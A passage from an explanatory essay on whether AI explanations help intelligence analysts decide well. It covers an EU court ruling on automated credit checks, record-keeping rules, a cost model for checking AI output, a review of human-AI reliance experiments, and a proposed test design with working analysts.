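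Case C-203/22 began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

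Such a what-if explanation suits a credit check better than the port forecast. The company based its decision on the score, so a customer who learns what would have changed the score also knows what would have changed the decision. A what-if explanation of the port forecast doesn't show what would have changed the captain's decision, because the captain doesn't act on the forecast.

The words "actually applied" in effect require faithfulness, which MAST does not measure. A fluent rationale that a language model writes afterwards would not satisfy the ruling unless someone could show that it described the real procedure. Under the ruling, a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A cleared reviewer could do a similar job for an analyst who can't see a source, although the ruling creates no right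 to this. The GDPR doesn't cover national security work, and a separate EU directive governs police data.

### Keeping the record

An explanation requested a year later depends on what the service kept. ICD 206 lists chat transcripts as an example of sources that an agency doesn't routinely store. If an analyst cites such a source, the agency must keep a record of it for at least one year. If the assessment has a stated period of validity, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter.

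A transcript of the analyst's conversation with the agent would preserve the question and answer, but it would not show which passages the model received or which version of the model was used. Nobody could repeat the run without those details. A police analyst who has to defend the work in court would also need them, possibly long after the year was up.

In an emergency, an agency may issue an assessment without its sources and add them in endnotes within 30 days. The port assessment could qualify, since the ship may sail within 72 hours. The decision-maker would have to act before seeing the endnotes. The analyst would have to save the agent's log when the agent runs the search, because the same search a month later might return different reports.

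## Whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

Analytic standards are based on the assumption that an analyst who receives better reasons will make better judgements. Researchers have tested this assumption in dozens of experiments, mostly with members of the public. Explanations often made no difference, and sometimes they led people to accept more wrong advice. They seem to help mainly when they make an output easier to check.

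### When a check is worth the time

An analyst can accept an output as it stands or check it first. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *L* the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and *c* the cost of the check. If the check always finds the error, it pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If an AI system's output has a 15% chance of error and an unnoticed error wastes ten hours, checking the output saves at most 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 hours on average. A rational analyst would therefore skip a two-hour check and lose 1.5 hours on average. If an explanation shortens the check to twenty minutes, perhaps by linking a claim to the relevant paragraph of a report, the analyst should check every time, which reduces the average time lost from 1.5 hours to twenty minutes.

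If the explanation cut the check only to 1 hour 40 minutes, the analyst should still skip the check. If the check took only an hour without the explanation, the analyst would already be doing it, and with the explanation would save forty minutes but catch no more errors. An experiment that counted only errors would show no benefit in either case.

An explanation can also change the analyst's estimate of *p*, the chance of error. Suppose a fluent rationale persuades the analyst that *p* is 2% when it is really 15%. The check now seems worth only 12 minutes, so even the 20-minute version seems too long.

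Real checks miss some errors and raise some false alarms. If a check catches a share *d* of the errors, and leads the analyst to reject a share *f* of the correct outputs at a loss of *M* each, it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* > *c*

If *d* is 80%, *f* is 10% and *M* is two hours, the left side is 1.2 − 0.17, or about an hour, so the twenty-minute check is still worthwhile.

In intelligence work, the loss *L* is hard to estimate and falls largely on people other than the analyst. If a decision-maker sends a patrol boat and the ship is not carrying arms, the decision-maker bears most of the loss. An analyst who bears only a small part of it will check less than the service would want, however good the explanation is.

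### Experiments before language models

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people rely on it. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The main task was to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the exit the AI suggested. This path ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

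Showing the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but took more effort to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance.

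In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Analysts can't expect this kind of help from most real systems. Every wrong answer in the maze studies came with a visible mistake, but an agent can cite accurate reports and still reach the wrong conclusion.

In many earlier experiments, the problem was instead that the AI was much more accurate than the participants. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a task, an explanation could raise scores just by persuading people to accept the AI's answers.

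In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks that people and AI did about equally well. Roughly 100 crowdworkers per version of the experiment judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance.

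On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, people given an explanation caught more of the AI's errors, possibly because those errors were easy to see. Even explanations chosen by an expert brought no significant gain over showing only the AI's confidence. Under the checking model, this may be because someone who wants to know whether a review is positive still has to read it, even with the highlights.

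Designers can also try to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, while others first had to click, wait 30 seconds, or record their own answer.

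| When the AI was wrong | Accepted its wrong ingredient | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Click, wait or answer first | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The three delaying methods worked about equally well, so the experiment provides no basis for preferring recording an answer first over waiting 30 seconds. None of them raised overall accuracy across the meals. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more, so a service that chooses tools by asking analysts which they prefer may choose ones that make them more likely to accept the AI's errors. Everyone who had the AI also had an explanation, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the explanations separately.

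*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. The analysis grouped explanations that let people check an answer with those that did not, so some kinds of explanation may still help.

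Who was better at the task mattered more. Combining people and AI produced a gain when the people were better and a loss when the AI was better. One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

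### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write explanations that anyone can read, whereas a heat map usually needs interpretation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of these explanations separately from that of sources. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each person saw every combination of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

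| What people saw | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more than with correct ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

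The best version depends on how often the tool is right. When half of its answers were wrong, people made correct decisions most often with sources alone (52.6%, against 51.5% with both). If they behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, they would make more correct decisions with both (74%, against 69% with sources alone). They would still accept more of the wrong answers with both, so a service that compared only overall accuracy could buy the version that leads to more of these errors.

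The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so part of the gap may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. One gave "yes" as the answer to the question about Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planned which ones would, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, software that points out contradictions could give analysts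 an easy way to check explanations.

Later experiments have mostly not found that model-written explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model changed neither accuracy nor reliance when people predicted incomes or reoffending. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and that people took longer to decide. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people were no better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

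Seeing a model's probabilities may sometimes help people recover from its wrong predictions more than reading its explanation does. On the visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recovered from a wrong prediction 37.5% of the time when they saw probabilities and 16.2% of the time when they read an explanation. However, those who saw probabilities also agreed with correct predictions less often (75.8% versus 84.2%), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

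Arguments for and against an answer may work better than arguments only for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Judging by their figures, people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when given no explanation, 58% when given an argument for the answer, and 47% when given arguments for and against it. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the differences could be due to chance. The house-price experiment also suggested that two-sided arguments work better.

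The largest summary is more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002).

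That would also happen if explanations made people follow a good AI more often, whether or not they understood it better. The paper reports no similar link for the stricter comparison with the better of the two, which was possible for only 171 of the results. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers treat the link as a hypothesis to test.

### Checking, track records and simpler models

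*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve a decision only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from published experiments. In five, the explanation made verification possible, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so when the person saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were public, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

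Verification helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, like the route through a large maze. A failed check may not prove the opposite answer, since a path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no way out. Fok and Weld imagine asking which of three exits is nearest. A valid path to one exit would not settle this, but they expect that the shortest path to each exit would.

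The port example has the same structure. The analyst can confirm that the dockworker mentioned weapons by opening his report, but also needs the strongest case for each rival hypothesis to verify the conclusion about arms.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. Nineteen students judged whether a model's answers to maths problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning, but the group was too small for this difference to show that the reasoning did harm. In larger tests that mostly used language models as the readers, training that made a model more accurate did not make its errors easier to spot, and neither did rewording its reasons. Adding outside information, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same problem or the results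 of a fact-check, did make errors easier to spot.

An objection to Fok and Weld is that they consider one decision at a time. An analyst who uses a detector every day can learn from its explanations that it confuses barges with ships, even if no single explanation settles a case. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn how a model behaves over time, and that explanations have other uses, such as finding faults in a model. Analysts also have to justify their judgements to reviewers, and an experiment on accuracy doesn't measure whether explanations help with that.

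Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain individual outputs of medical AI, and that doctors should instead base their trust on thorough validation of the system's performance. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. For the port detector, this means measuring how many of its flags are correct at this port before spending money on heat maps.

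If 15% of the detector's flags are right, its track record gives the analyst reason to doubt all of them but doesn't show which ones to keep. Fok and Weld point out that someone who simply defers to whichever party has the better record can never do better than that party. Validation also needs many similar cases with known answers, and a service may have seen only a few arms deliveries at closed berths. Ghassemi's side could answer that heat maps don't show which flags are wrong either, as the tests on chest X-rays found, but a link to the original image often does.

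Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand without a separate explanation. She reasoned that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that simpler models have to be less accurate, especially when the data are meaningful and well organised.

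Rudin's proposal suits the port forecast quite well. If the model added points for a food delivery and subtracted them for a broken propeller, an analyst who learned that the food went to another ship could correct the forecast by hand. The proposal is much harder to apply to an agent that reads 4,000 reports, since nobody knows how to do that work with a short list of rules. Fok and Weld also cite two studies in which models that were interpretable from the start did not lead to significantly better decisions than models with explanations added afterwards. Those studies measured people's decisions, though, and a readable model also lets an auditor find faults before anyone uses it.

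The three positions differ on where effort should go, but none supports adding a fluent rationale when nobody can check the output and nobody has validated the system.

### How far results from the public carry over

Most of these experiments lasted about 15 to 20 minutes and paid participants a few dollars. Analysts know their subject, have more at stake and use the same tool for months. Their knowledge should make many checks easier. An analyst who has watched a port for years may see at once that a highlighted shape is a crane, while a crowdworker would have to guess.

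The tendency to follow wrong advice probably carries over to analysts. Radiologists also followed wrong advice, whether or not it came with step-by-step reasoning, and extra information did not measurably help airport officers match faces. Training is also unlikely to stop people from responding to effort and reward, since analysts have deadlines too.

Effect sizes are much less certain. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. In 2026, they found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, so results from crowdworkers may understate the benefits for professionals. Neither analysis shows whether analysts respond differently to explanations in particular. A service can use the experiments with the public to decide which designs to test, but should not copy their percentages into a business case.

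Analysts also work with more than one tool. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that analysts looking for crimes by the same offender often checked the AI's suggestions against their usual table of offenders' behaviour. An experiment without this table would make them look more dependent on the AI than they are.

### Testing one element with working analysts

A service can test an explanation requirement by removing one element of the explanation and seeing how analysts' decisions change. For example, to learn whether its tool should display a notice when two reports share a source, the service could build two versions that differ only in this notice and give analysts cases in which it has planted errors. Each analyst uses both versions, half starting with one and half with the other, and each case appears equally often in both, so that neither practice nor an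 easy case favours one version.

Analysts should be able to catch some of the planted errors from the notice, such as the agent counting one docker twice. Other errors, such as a mistranslated date, should be undetectable from the notice, to test whether it makes analysts less careful about everything else. A third version with an equally long but uninformative notice would show whether any effect comes from the content or just from the extra text. The cases should come from an exercise, so that no planted error reaches a decision-maker.

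The service then measures accuracy, time, and how often analysts accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. Accuracy alone is misleading because, as Zhu and colleagues note, someone who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%. Counting wrongly accepted outputs isn't enough either, because people who accept none can still differ in accuracy. Fok and Weld imagine two people who catch every error made by an AI that is right 10% of the time, then attempt those problems themselves. One solves 80% of problems unaided and the other 50%, so they get 82% and 55% of the answers right.

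Suppose the test gave these invented results:

| | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 35% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 10% | 15% |
| Time per case | 20 minutes | 24 minutes |

The checking model can turn them into a decision. Assume that accepting a wrong output costs ten hours, rejecting a correct one costs an hour, and 15% of the tool's outputs are wrong. The average cost per case, in minutes, is

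without the notice: 20 + (0.15 × 0.50 × 600) + (0.85 × 0.10 × 60) ≈ 70

with the notice: 24 + (0.15 × 0.35 × 600) + (0.85 × 0.15 × 60) ≈ 63

The notice saves about seven minutes per case, but it would add about five if only 2% of outputs were wrong. The two versions take the same time at an error rate of about 7.5%, so a service might keep the notice for a new agent and drop it once the agent has proved reliable on similar questions.

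Such a test needs a fair number of analysts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) shows that this is feasible. The study collected 2,544 judgements from 32 intelligence analysts, though it tested training in spotting AI-generated images rather than the effect of explanations. A port case takes much longer to judge than an image, so each analyst would judge fewer. If 32 analysts each judged 12 cases, half of them with planted errors, each version would get 96 judgements of wrong outputs. A fall from 50% to 35% would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 29 percentage points, treating the judgements as independent. If only a quarter of the cases had errors, the interval would include zero.

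Planting so many errors makes the test more sensitive but less realistic, because analysts who find a mistake in every second case will become suspicious. The calculation above partly compensates by applying the tool's real error rate afterwards, but it can't correct for the extra vigilance. A single session also can't show how analysts' behaviour changes as they get used to the tool. SmartBook's analysts checked less over time, so the service should repeat the test after several weeks of ordinary work, with new cases and fewer planted errors.
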